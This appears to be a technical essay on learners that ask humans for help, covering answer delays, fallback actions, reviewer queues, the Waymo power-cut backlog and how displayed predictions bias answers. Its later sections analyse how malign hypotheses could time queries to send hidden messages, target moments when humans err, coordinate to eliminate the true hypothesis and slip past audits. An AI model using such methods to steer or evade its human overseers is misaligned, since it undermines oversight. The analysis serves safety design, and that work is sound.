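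1. **Repeat** if most errors of that kind disappear on a second asking and people are right well over half the time. Ask the same person again if the errors are slips, and someone else if they are personal habits. Stop when another answer would barely lower the error rate. In the example with 4% persistent errors, going from one answer to three removes 4.9 percentage points, and going from three to five removes only 0.9.
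2. **Escalate** to a more reliable judge if the errors survive repetition, if the answers stay split, or if people are usually wrong about that kind of case. It is worth the cost when the reduction in the error rate, multiplied by the harm of a wrong answer, exceeds the price of the better judge. If a panel is wrong 4% of the time, a specialist 1%, and a wrong answer costs £1,000, a specialist is worth up to £30 per case. A random sample of unanimous verdicts should also go to the specialist, to catch shared mistakes.
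3. **Accept an abstention** if either output would be harmless, as with a blur that could be a 5 or a 7. Otherwise, pass the case to a better judge. If that judge also abstains, don't press for a guess. Keep all the hypotheses involved and treat the case as unresolved.

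## Acting while an answer is late or missing

A learner sometimes has to act while its question is still unanswered. A scan can wait until the radiologist comes back, but a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres every second it waits for an answer.

The proofs in the earlier sections avoid this problem by assuming that the answer arrives in the same time step as the question. If the demonstrator doesn't answer, the Bayesian imitator has no action to take. Most work on active learning also assumes instant answers, according to *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022). Finite delays are common in practice but little studied, and in the extreme case the label never arrives. A survey, *Active learning for data streams* (2023), lists the expected delay as one factor to consider when designing a strategy.

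### What a delay costs in questions

Suppose each answer arrives after D further steps. A false hypothesis may be the only one to disagree on D + 1 cases in a row, and the learner asks about all of them because the first answer comes too late to prevent the other questions. The same can happen with each of the other false hypotheses, so with N hypotheses the maximum number of queries rises from N − 1 to (N − 1)(D + 1). With ten hypotheses and D = 4, the maximum rises from 9 to 45.

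If the answers are correct, the learner makes at most (D + 1)(N − 1) queries in total. This limit comes from comparing it with D + 1 copies of itself that take turns, so that with D = 4 each copy handles every fifth case. Each copy has its answer before its next turn, so it makes at most N − 1 queries. A single learner that pools all the answers knows at least as much as any copy, so it makes no more queries than the copies do together.

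*Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) traces this device to a 2002 result by Weinberger and Ordentlich and extends it to delays that vary. For varying delays, the largest number of answers outstanding at any one time replaces D, including in the query bound. The paper studies learners that act on every case and receive feedback later. If regret after n cases is at most f(n) with prompt feedback, a fixed delay of D steps raises the limit to (D + 1) × f(n/(D + 1)). When f grows as √n, a delay of four steps multiplies the limit by about 2.2.

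Delay does much less harm when nobody arranges the cases to make learning hard. If answers are correct but arrive D steps late, the learner has the same information that a learner with immediate answers had D steps earlier. When cases arrive at random from a fixed distribution, its chance of asking is also the same as the other learner's was D steps earlier, so the delay adds at most D queries on average. In the example, that is four extra queries instead of 36. Joulani and colleagues find the same contrast for regret, which delay multiplies in adversarial problems but only adds to in random ones. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) splits the regret into the amount the learner would have had with immediate feedback and a term for how far its predictions drift while feedback is outstanding. All these bounds limit total regret, so they don't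 rule out a single disastrous action during the wait.

Under a strike budget, a false hypothesis can collect D more strikes before the learner receives the answer that removes it. The delay therefore adds to the allowance rather than multiplying it, and the limit on queries becomes (N − 1)(k + 1 + D) + k. With ten hypotheses, k = 2 and D = 4, the limit is 65 queries, compared with 29 when answers arrive without delay.

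More questions also bring more wrong answers. If each answer independently has a 4% chance of being wrong, the enumeration algorithm has a 69% chance of keeping the true hypothesis through nine queries but only a 16% chance through 45. In this worst case, however, the learner receives five answers about the same dissenting hypothesis, and if they conflict, they eliminate every hypothesis on the list. The empty list is a warning to the designer that could not occur with prompt yes/no answers, which always leave at least one hypothesis.

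A designer can avoid the extra questions by keeping only one open at a time and holding every other disputed case until the answer comes. Each answer then removes at least one hypothesis, and the limit is N − 1 again. However, a held case may have to wait for several answers.

When answers go missing at random, the learner only has to ask a few more questions. If a fifth of them never arrive, it needs about 11 questions on average to get nine answers. It's worse if people consistently skip one kind of question, because the learner can't tell apart hypotheses that differ only on those questions, so it never stops asking.

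### What to do in the meantime

**Stopping** preserves the guarantee against unassisted errors as long as nothing bad can happen while the learner is stopped. Kosoy's prior-mass rule relied on a similar assumption, that asking can't make safe behaviour unsafe. That assumption is reasonable for a pile of scans, at least for a few hours, but not for a moving car, because stopping is itself a manoeuvre and a stationary car is an obstacle to everyone behind it. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski gives the example of a car that asks for feedback just when it has to swerve to avoid a crash. He has a malign hypothesis in mind, but ordinary uncertainty could also cause such a request, since emergencies are unusual and hypotheses tend to disagree about unusual situations.

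**A fallback action** that the designer has approved in advance, such as slowing down and pulling over, lets the learner do something more sensible than freeze. The guarantee then depends on this action being safe in every state where the learner might wait. In the earlier example, the imitator outputs "yes" with probability 0.6, outputs "no" with probability 0.1 and queries with probability 0.3. If "no" is the fallback and no answers come, the imitator outputs "no" with probability 0.4, four times the demonstrator's 0.1. With prompt answers, the ratio was 1.3. The probability of every other action stays at or below the demonstrator's, so the designer needs a separate safety argument only for the fallback.

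**An action that is safe under every plausible hypothesis** is a better choice where one exists. Kosoy's delegative agent already makes this check before it acts. The guarantee holds during the delay as long as the true hypothesis is among the plausible ones, and unlike a fixed fallback, the action can vary with the situation. But there may be no such action. If one hypothesis is that a lorry is too close behind and another is that a child is in the road ahead, braking is unsafe under the first and driving on is unsafe under the second. The action must also leave another safe action available at the next step, and so on until the answer arrives. Braking, for example, may be safe at first but leave the car stopped on a level crossing.

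The imitator can make a similar choice by scaling up the probabilities on which its hypotheses agree until they sum to 1, so 0.6 and 0.1 become 0.86 and 0.14. Each action is then at most 1/(1 − θ) times as likely as it would be under the demonstrator, where θ is the query probability. This limit is 1.43 here, not much worse than 1.3, but it rises to 10 when θ is 0.9. When the hypotheses disagree completely, the imitator has no probabilities to scale up.

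**Following the leading hypothesis** lets the learner make unassisted errors again. Suppose the learner follows the majority of its ten hypotheses while it waits, and all the answers are correct. Each error means that at least half the list is wrong, but with D = 4 the learner can make four more errors before the first answer removes that half. The list can halve three times, with up to five errors each time, so the learner may make up to 15 errors. If it stopped instead, it would make no errors but might have to stop up to 45 times. For sorting news items, the errors are probably preferable to the stops.

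The leading hypothesis can also change while the learner waits, as answers to older questions come in. One commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* pointed out that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each comes from a harmless hypothesis. For example, a car may hit an obstacle if it starts to pass on the left under one hypothesis and then switches halfway to another under which it would pass on the right.

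Whichever option the designer picks, the log must record that nobody answered. If the learner counts silence as a yes, it records answers the human never gave, and these can lead it to reject the true hypothesis. A late answer is still good evidence, and the order in which answers arrive doesn't affect the final weights under either elimination or Bayesian updating. But the learner has to match each answer to the case as it was when the learner asked. If someone looks at the live camera and replies "the road is clear", the road may still have been blocked at the time of the question.

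### How much warning a person needs

The best data on delay come from cars that drive themselves until they reach a situation they can't handle, then ask the driver to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on these handovers in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. In one analysis they cite, covering 520 cases, the average was 2.72 seconds, but the means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 76 metres in the average time, 19 metres in the shortest and 550 metres in the longest.

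Some drivers react much more slowly than average, so a designer who plans for the average leaves many people too little time. Researchers often test a seven-second warning, which some studies found too short for most drivers. Suggested warnings range from 5 to 15 seconds. Drivers are still responding after they first touch the brake, and Liang and colleagues calculate that the suggested warnings leave an average of six seconds after the driver has reacted, more than twice the reaction time.

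*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* reports real-vehicle tests in which two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before leaving their lane, which is too late for the request to be of practical use.

Cohen proposes warning the demonstrator a few steps before a likely query. Someone who is already driving in a simulator when the query comes can answer in the same step, as the proof requires. The further ahead the learner looks, the more often it raises a false alarm.

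Demski asked whether the human then has to act as if they were always driving the car, so that they are ready whenever a call comes. Cohen replied that a small team could cover many cars, because each warning needs only a few seconds.

Which of them is right depends on how many warnings are false alarms. Suppose a car really needs help twice an hour and each warning occupies a person for 15 seconds. If one warning in ten leads to a question, the car takes up five minutes of attention an hour, so one person could cover at most twelve cars. If only one in a hundred does, the car takes up 50 minutes an hour, and someone is driving it almost full time. Frequent early warnings have another drawback. Liang and colleagues report that drivers can mistake an early request for a false alarm, which is dangerous if they ignore it.

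Looking ahead also works only for disagreements that the hypotheses can predict. A tyre can come off the lorry in front without warning. In the same discussion, Kosoy proposed keeping such learners out of cars and using them only in research, where they can usually wait for an answer, to help design a second, better system.

### Queues

The delay has been fixed so far, but in practice it depends on how many other questions people have to answer. Suppose a team can answer 60 questions an hour, questions arrive at random, and the time each one takes varies randomly around one minute. The standard formula for a single queue then gives an average time from question to answer of 1/(60 − q) hours, where q is the number of questions arriving per hour.

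| Questions per hour | Average time to an answer | Answers that take over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2 minutes | 0.7% |
| 50 | 6 minutes | 19% |
| 55 | 12 minutes | 43% |
| 58 | 30 minutes | 72% |

Going from 50 to 58 questions an hour adds 16% to the work and makes the delay five times as long. A designer who wants 99% of answers within ten minutes can accept only about 32 questions an hour, which leaves the team idle nearly half the time. A manager looking at costs will be tempted to cut that idle time.

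The formula assumes that questions arrive independently, but they may not if the learners have the same hypotheses. When something new happens, those hypotheses start to disagree in every learner at once. If 300 learners ask at the same moment and no other questions come in, the last one gets its answer after five hours. If the usual 50 questions an hour continue, the team reduces the backlog by only ten an hour and needs about 30 hours to clear it.

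Christiano raised a larger version of this worry in a comment on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He wrote that one of the big open problems is whether waiting is safe, or whether all the aligned systems are likely to block at the same time. Kosoy replied that one could start with a single AI project that works out how to organize the world, instead of trillions of robots under human oversight. That would leave fewer systems that could block together, but companies already run fleets that ask people for help.

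### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go. Waymo (2026) told the state regulator in a filing that the cars wait for an answer, which usually comes promptly. The cars had no notable trouble for the first hours of the outage. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

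Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help to continue. Not all of these stops were at dark signals, and some had to do with ordinary congestion. More than 96% of the 1,593 stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and acknowledged that the backlog contributed to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed.

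The same surge delayed people trying to get the cars moved. The head of the Department of Emergency Management said at a city hearing that staff had called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold (The Voice of San Francisco). Waymo attributed the slow hotline to the surge in requests from cars, according to the county transportation authority's summary of the hearing (SFCTA). Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines.

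Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. Each car followed its design, and waiting for confirmation is cautious for one car at one junction, but many cars waiting at once block the streets. A designer therefore has to judge a fallback by what happens when the whole fleet uses it at once, including how it affects the people who are supposed to answer. Prompt answers alone would not have been enough, because an answer can also be wrong, as the one about the school bus in Austin was three weeks later.

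Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic signals, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests.

A fleet of consensus learners could make a similar saving by sharing its hypothesis weights. If 300 cars are waiting because of the same disagreement, one correct answer settles it for all of them in about a minute instead of five hours. The fleet should put the question that holds up the most cars first in the queue. Because a wrong answer would mislead all 300 cars, the fleet should also get answers from several people before any car acts. Five people's answers would still take only about five minutes of the team's time.

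## Keeping the question from changing the answer

When Waymo's cars asked for help during the San Francisco power cut, their questions held up traffic and slowed the people answering them. Most guarantees for learners that ask for help assume that questions have no such side effects, an assumption that can fail in three ways.

- The question changes what the human says. A radiologist who sees "the model predicts no tumour" beside a scan may answer differently from one who sees only the scan.
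- The question changes the world. A car that waits for an answer blocks the junction, and a nurse who stops to answer leaves a patient alone.
- A hypothesis chooses when the learner asks. By disagreeing at the right moment, it can send the question to a tired person at the end of a shift, even if the question itself changes nothing.

The fairness condition in the imitation theorems rules out the first two problems but not the third. A fair demonstrator can be much less reliable at 3 am than at noon, as long as the record of past queries does not affect her answers.

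### Which bounds need fairness

For each step k, the record contains a number q_k, which is 1 if the demonstrator chose the action and 0 if the imitator did. The probability of observation o_t after action a_t is μ(o_t | h_<t, q_t, a_t), where h_<t is the history before step t. Cohen and colleagues call the environment fair if this probability does not depend on q_k for any k ≤ t. The demonstrator is fair if the probabilities of her actions, given h_<t, do not depend on q_k for any k < t. Her condition excludes step t because she acts only when q_t is 1.

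A driver who has to take over suddenly is not a fair demonstrator, because she reacts more slowly when the imitator has been driving (the latest q_k are 0) than when she has been driving all along (every q_k is 1). Showing a demonstrator the hypotheses' predictions on a screen also makes her unfair if they influence her. The imitator computes its weights only from the steps at which it queried, so the same events with a different query record could show her different predictions.

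Three of the results hold without fairness: the query probability tends to zero, the true hypothesis stays plausible with probability at least 1 − α/w, and the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's. The proofs compare the hypotheses with the demonstrator after the history that actually occurred, including its query record. A hypothesis can have the demonstrator brake late after a long time without a query. If she does, her answers match that hypothesis, and the argument about its inverse weight still applies.

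However, her reaction to being asked must then be part of the true hypothesis, which usually lowers its prior weight, w. One prior that Cohen and colleagues suggest halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit in its program. If describing her reaction takes ten more bits, w falls by a factor of 1,024, and the designer must lower α by the same factor to keep α/w unchanged. The bound on the sum of cubed query probabilities then grows about a trillionfold, and the limit on the expected number of queries grows about 10,000-fold.

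A reaction to displayed predictions is even harder to include. To predict the reaction, a hypothesis would need the contents of the screen, and computing them would mean running all the plausible hypotheses, including itself. The designer can avoid this computation by recording the screen as part of the observation, but the observations then depend on the query record, so the environment is no longer fair.

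The other two results do need fairness, because they compare what happens under the imitator with what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted throughout. One is the theorem about unlikely events, and the other bounds the KL divergence. This divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of a run's probability under the imitator to its probability under the demonstrator, averaged over the imitator's runs. Over t steps the bound grows as t^(2/3), so the divergence per step tends to zero. A low divergence means the imitator rarely does what the demonstrator would almost never do, though it may leave out some things she would do.

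Both proofs divide a run's probability under the imitator by its probability under the demonstrator. This should leave at most the earlier factor of 1 + θ per step, where θ is the query probability. The observation probabilities cancel only if the environment responds to an action the same way no matter who chose it. The demonstrator's probabilities cancel only if she acts the same way after a record containing zeros as after a record of ones.

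Suppose a driver fails to brake for a pedestrian once in 10,000 times when she has been driving all along, but one time in ten when she has to take over suddenly. With θ at 0.3, fairness would limit the imitator's failure rate to 1.3 in 10,000. The real rate is at least 3%, because the imitator calls on her three times in ten and she fails in a tenth of those cases. It can be as high as 13%, because the imitator has also learned from her late reactions.

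Even small violations can greatly weaken the bound over a long run. If the query record can raise the probability of what happens at each step by a factor of 1.001, then over 10,000 steps the bound on the ratio grows by a factor of 1.001^10,000, or about 22,000.

Cohen and colleagues defend the condition by pointing out that it is unclear what imitation achieves if the environment treats identical actions differently. In the comments under *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski asked whether Cohen was assuming that the computer has no causal influence on the person it imitates. Cohen replied that the theory covers a fair demonstrator, and that in practice the computer is not among the most important causes of a person's behaviour. The second claim is plausible for a travel agent with other work to do, but less so for someone whose whole job is to answer the learner's questions.

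### The argument about timing

Demski's main objection to the consensus algorithm was that a bad hypothesis could make it ask when the human would answer badly, or when asking is harmful in itself. He didn't think keeping the system away from urgent decisions would be enough. Any request for feedback influences the outside world, and a malign hypothesis only has to trigger a request when the knock-on effects would lead to a catastrophe.

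Cohen gave several replies:

1. A malign hypothesis has only "one moment to err". To trigger a query, it has to make a wrong prediction, and the learner then discards it.
2. The timing of one query carries very little information. Cohen took step number 469,712 as an example, wrote it as 20 binary digits, and asked what anyone would do with such a message, even from a deeply wise sender. He doubted that even a billion well-timed requests could cause human extinction through their knock-on effects.
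3. If several hypotheses tried to spell out a longer message together, any other hypothesis could disrupt it. The designer could also add a one-in-a-million chance of a query at every step.
4. An imitator would reproduce the human's poor action whether or not it asked.

He added that one malign hypothesis might make an ordinary predictor fail, but a consensus learner would fail only if a supermajority of malign hypotheses worked together.

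Demski answered that a sufficiently intelligent malign hypothesis could exploit the request for feedback as an output channel. This felt like "case closed" to him. He would concede the point if the human demonstrated all the time and the learner only chose which data to use, but then the human would never be able to stop demonstrating. Cohen's proposal to warn the human a few steps ahead did not reassure him, and he asked whether it was supposed to be airtight.

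Cohen thought this way of reasoning was useful for choosing research problems but not for estimating probabilities. Someone who treats every channel as fatal does not distinguish 20 bits from an unlimited number, and Cohen thought it likely that the first is safe and the second is not. Demski still called the channel his main worry, and a week later wrote that he intended to continue the discussion.

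### A message and a choice of moment

Cohen's figure of 20 bits is right for a message sent by the timing of one query, since a query at one of a million steps can convey log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20, bits. A hundred hypotheses that each triggered one query could convey about 1,470 bits, the length of a text message, if they shared a code and nothing else triggered queries. As Cohen said, ordinary disagreements would garble the message. His random queries would hardly add to this, because at a rate of one per million steps they add about one query to the whole run and still leave about 19 of the 20 bits.

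However, a bad hypothesis can do damage even if nobody reads a message. It can trigger a question at a moment when the human will answer wrongly, and 20 bits are enough to pick one moment out of a million. If a radiologist makes a disastrous mistake on one scan in a million, a thousand randomly chosen questions would almost certainly miss that scan, but a hypothesis that can identify it can make the learner ask about it.

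The knock-on effects that Demski feared are harder for a hypothesis to predict, and so to exploit, than direct effects such as a car stopping in front of a lorry. Direct effects can also undermine the reply that an imitator would have taken the same action anyway. A commenter under *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* pointed out that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events. Kosoy's assumption there, that asking cannot make safe behaviour unsafe, rules out only the harmful effects, while fairness rules out harmless ones too.

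If the human demonstrated all the time, as in Demski's hypothetical, these physical effects would disappear because nobody would have to be called. For a learner that seeks the truth, the choice of moment would still matter, because a bad hypothesis could determine which of the human's actions count as evidence and skew the evidence towards the worst moments. The designer could prevent this by having the learner update on all of the actions, which would already be available.

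### When a wrong answer spares the hypothesis that asked

If the target is the human's behaviour, a hypothesis that disagrees with the human's answer loses weight, and if the answer is poor, the human would have given it anyway. If the target is the truth, a wrong answer can make the learner discard the true hypothesis. Suppose that in the running example h₁ to h₉ give yes, the right answer, and h₁₀ gives no. If the human says yes, the learner deletes h₁₀, as Cohen expected. If she says no, the learner deletes the other nine, including the true one, and acts on h₁₀ from then on.

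Even when the answers are correct, a hypothesis that gives probabilities may lose only part of its influence with each query. Suppose the demonstrator says yes 90% of the time, the true hypothesis gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, and a bad one gives it 0.8. The imitator queries with probability 0.1, and each answer lowers the bad hypothesis's relative weight by only about 4% on average, so it takes about 125 answers to reduce that weight a hundredfold. If the bad hypothesis gives 0.85 instead, the query probability falls to 0.05 and the same reduction takes about 420 answers. A smaller deviation therefore gives the bad hypothesis less influence over whether the imitator queries at any one moment, but lets it affect many more queries before it loses its weight.

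Bad hypotheses can be dangerous in this way without coordinating, because each one benefits from a wrong answer and so would separately choose moments when people make mistakes. If nine bad hypotheses all choose the same moment, and people are wrong half the time at such moments, the enumeration algorithm has a 50% chance of keeping the true hypothesis. If they choose nine different moments, the chance falls to 0.2%.

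Cohen and Christiano disagreed about whether malign hypotheses would spread out by choosing different moments to act. They were discussing hypotheses that try to act without triggering a query, but the same reasoning applies here. Cohen argued that spreading out would wear down the humans, which would help the malign hypotheses as a group but give no single one a reason to do it. Christiano replied that a moment chosen by many hypotheses is more likely to trigger a query, so competent ones would choose other moments. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, expected that they could coordinate. Christiano's reason for spreading out is weaker for hypotheses that try to get a wrong answer from the human, because choosing the same moment as others doesn't have that disadvantage. But hypotheses with different information could still choose different moments by chance.

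A strike rule doesn't always protect the true hypothesis from wrong answers. Suppose a bad hypothesis disagrees with the true one only in situations where people are wrong half the time. Each answer is then equally likely to give a strike to either hypothesis, so both are equally likely to reach the limit first. Raising the limit from three strikes to thirty leaves the chance of discarding the true hypothesis at 50%, and so does requiring a larger gap in strikes before discarding one.

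A learner that knew the error rate at those moments would ignore the answers. The true hypothesis would then survive, but the disagreement would never end unless a better judge could settle it.

### Twenty questions at the worst moments

Suppose people are wrong half the time on 1% of cases and 0.5% of the time on the rest. Their average error rate is 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005, or about 1%. Twenty questions about random cases would get 0.2 wrong answers on average. If bad hypotheses cause all twenty questions to be about the error-prone cases, the average is ten. This could happen within about 2,000 cases, since roughly twenty of them would be error-prone.

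An error budget based on the average error rate would be far too small for questions on the error-prone cases. A budget of two wrong answers is enough for twenty random questions with probability 99.9%, but for twenty questions on the error-prone cases that probability falls to 0.02%. The designer would need a budget of 15 to be at least 99% sure of having enough for those cases.

That larger budget does not solve the problem, because it also allows more questions. With ten hypotheses and a budget of 15, the strike rule allows up to 159 questions, and if they all fall on error-prone cases, about 80 of the answers will be wrong. No budget is large enough once people are wrong on more than one in ten queried cases, and an adversary can push the error rate on those cases above that level even if the average is 1%.

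The bad hypotheses also don't have to match the error-prone cases perfectly. If only one in five of the chosen cases is error-prone, twenty questions produce 2.1 wrong answers on average, ten times as many as random questions would.

Some of the times when people make more mistakes are easy to predict. Anthropic's testers missed more dangerous commands late in a session, so a hypothesis with access to the session log could exploit this by waiting until a person had answered many questions. The designer should break down the audit by everything the hypotheses can observe, including the time of day, and plan for the error rate in the worst group. Removing the worst periods, for example by ending sessions earlier, is often easier than finding a learning rule that can tolerate their error rates.

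An audit of past queries measures the natural difficulty of the queried cases, but it can miss this kind of selection if a bad hypothesis has not yet begun to affect which cases are queried. The radiologist's 4% error rate in the audit does not limit her error rate on the next twenty questions if a bad hypothesis determines which ones are asked.

### How suggestions shift people's answers

Many systems that ask for help also show the person the machine's own answer. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how this affects people's answers in a preregistered experiment with 410 online workers and more than 7,000 annotations.

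The main task was to label 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the Covid pandemic, using 20 possible labels such as mistrust of vaccines or not wanting to get the virus. Five people labelled each excerpt in each version of the task. One group saw only the excerpt. The other groups also saw labels suggested by a language model, shown as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or as options already highlighted on the screen. Each person took part in only one version. The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested labels the workers also chose.

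| Workers who had to choose the label | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing the suggestions, so telling people that the labels came from AI did not prevent the effect. Unanimous answers were most common when the options were highlighted, at 38% of the suggested labels. Assuming people kept all the labels they would have chosen anyway, a majority also adopted about 70–80% of the suggestions it would otherwise have left out.

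Suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, had a weaker effect but still brought the overlap to 65% at the three-worker threshold. Model suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the data. The workers identified four excerpts in which a speaker was basing vaccine decisions on data when they had no suggestions, and 19 when they saw GPT-4's suggestions as plain text.

The suggestions also made the models look more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrong labels and missed ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. An audit of a consensus learner would overstate its accuracy in the same way if the auditors could see its predictions.

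People who saw suggestions generally felt more confident but did no better on questions testing whether they understood the task. The labels were a matter of interpretation, so adopting a suggested one was not necessarily a mistake. Specialists, or people answering factual questions, might be harder to sway. The experiment shows that people's answers can move a long way towards a suggestion, but it does not give designers an error rate they could use for scans or driving.

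A simple model shows how such a shift could affect the hypothesis weights. Suppose a person adopts the displayed prediction 70% of the time and otherwise answers independently, with a 10% error rate. Her answer is then wrong 3% of the time if the display is right and 73% of the time if it is wrong. Her agreement with the display multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.97/0.73, or only about 1.3, whereas independent agreement would multiply them by 9. About eight such agreements would provide as much evidence as one independent agreement. If she disagrees with the display, her answer still multiplies the odds that it is wrong by 9.

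The damage is severe if the learner treats the person's answers as independent. With two hypotheses and a required lead of three answers, it discards the true hypothesis in 0.14% of runs if she sees no predictions, but in about 95% if the screen always shows the false hypothesis's prediction.

### Hiding the predictions

The simplest remedy is to show the person the case without the hypotheses' predictions, their weights or how many of them disagree. In the study by Schroeder and colleagues, this took no extra time. Workers who saw no suggestions spent about 54 seconds on each excerpt, while those who saw GPT-4's suggestions spent 66 to 79 seconds, although the second group also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were.

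Hiding the predictions also withholds correct suggestions, which in the simple model reduce the person's error rate from 10% to 3%. The designer can keep some of this benefit by asking twice. The person first answers without seeing the predictions, and the learner updates its weights only from that answer. The learner then shows the predictions, and the person's second answer decides what to do in the present case. Asking twice takes longer, so it suits reading scans better than driving.

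If the learner asks only when its hypotheses disagree, the person can still infer from every question that the case is disputed. The person may then look more carefully, or may assume that the obvious answer must be wrong. An imitator trained on such answers learns how the person behaves when they know a case is disputed.

### Mixing in random questions

A learner can make its questions less revealing by also asking about cases on which its hypotheses agree. The random audit queries that protect against lock-in can also do this. Suppose the hypotheses disagree on one case in 1,000. If the learner asks about every disputed case and 1% of the others, only about one question in eleven concerns a disputed case.

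This requires eleven times as many questions, and each one still reveals a good deal, because a case the learner asks about is about 90 times as likely to be disputed as a random one. To reveal nothing, the learner would have to ask about every case, or ask about disputed cases at the same 1% rate as the others and act without help on the rest. Cohen's one query in a million would do almost nothing to hide which cases are disputed, since about 999 of every 1,000 questions would still concern disputed cases.

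Random questions also tire people, which could lower the quality of all their answers. Even with random questions, a bad hypothesis can determine when some questions are asked, because the learner still asks whenever that hypothesis disagrees.

If a case can wait, the learner can put the question in a queue for someone to answer at a random time during the next day's normal working hours. A hypothesis then can't influence the answer by triggering the question when the person is tired. It can still trigger questions about difficult cases, which need a better judge at any time of day. Queuing also delays the answers, which can lead to extra questions.

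### Comparing random and triggered questions

To check whether people answer less accurately when the learner's hypotheses disagree, a designer can compare answers to questions triggered by disagreement with answers to questions asked at random. The designer should match the two sets by kind of case, person and position in the session, and have a more reliable judge check the answers without knowing which set each came from. If people are wrong on 4% of the random questions and 8% of the triggered ones, the designer needs about 550 checked answers from each set for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

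A higher error rate on triggered questions could mean that the cases are harder in some way the matching missed. To check, the designer can give the same cases to comparable people at random times, mixed in with ordinary questions. If the error rate falls, the timing or the way of asking probably caused the extra errors, but if it stays the same, the cases are probably harder. This test requires people to answer more questions, and the new people must not see the original answers.

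Checking only a sample of questions is unlikely to catch a bad hypothesis that needs just a few wrong answers. But once the learner rarely asks, the designer can have every triggered question checked. In the example with a 1% average error rate, the chance of three or more errors in twenty random questions is 0.1%, so three errors among twenty triggered questions would strongly suggest that those questions differ from random ones.

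By then the learner may have discarded the true hypothesis. The designer should therefore keep the original list of hypotheses and the full log of answers, so that the learner can recompute its weights without the suspect answers. Until it does, it should stop acting on its own wherever stopping is safe.
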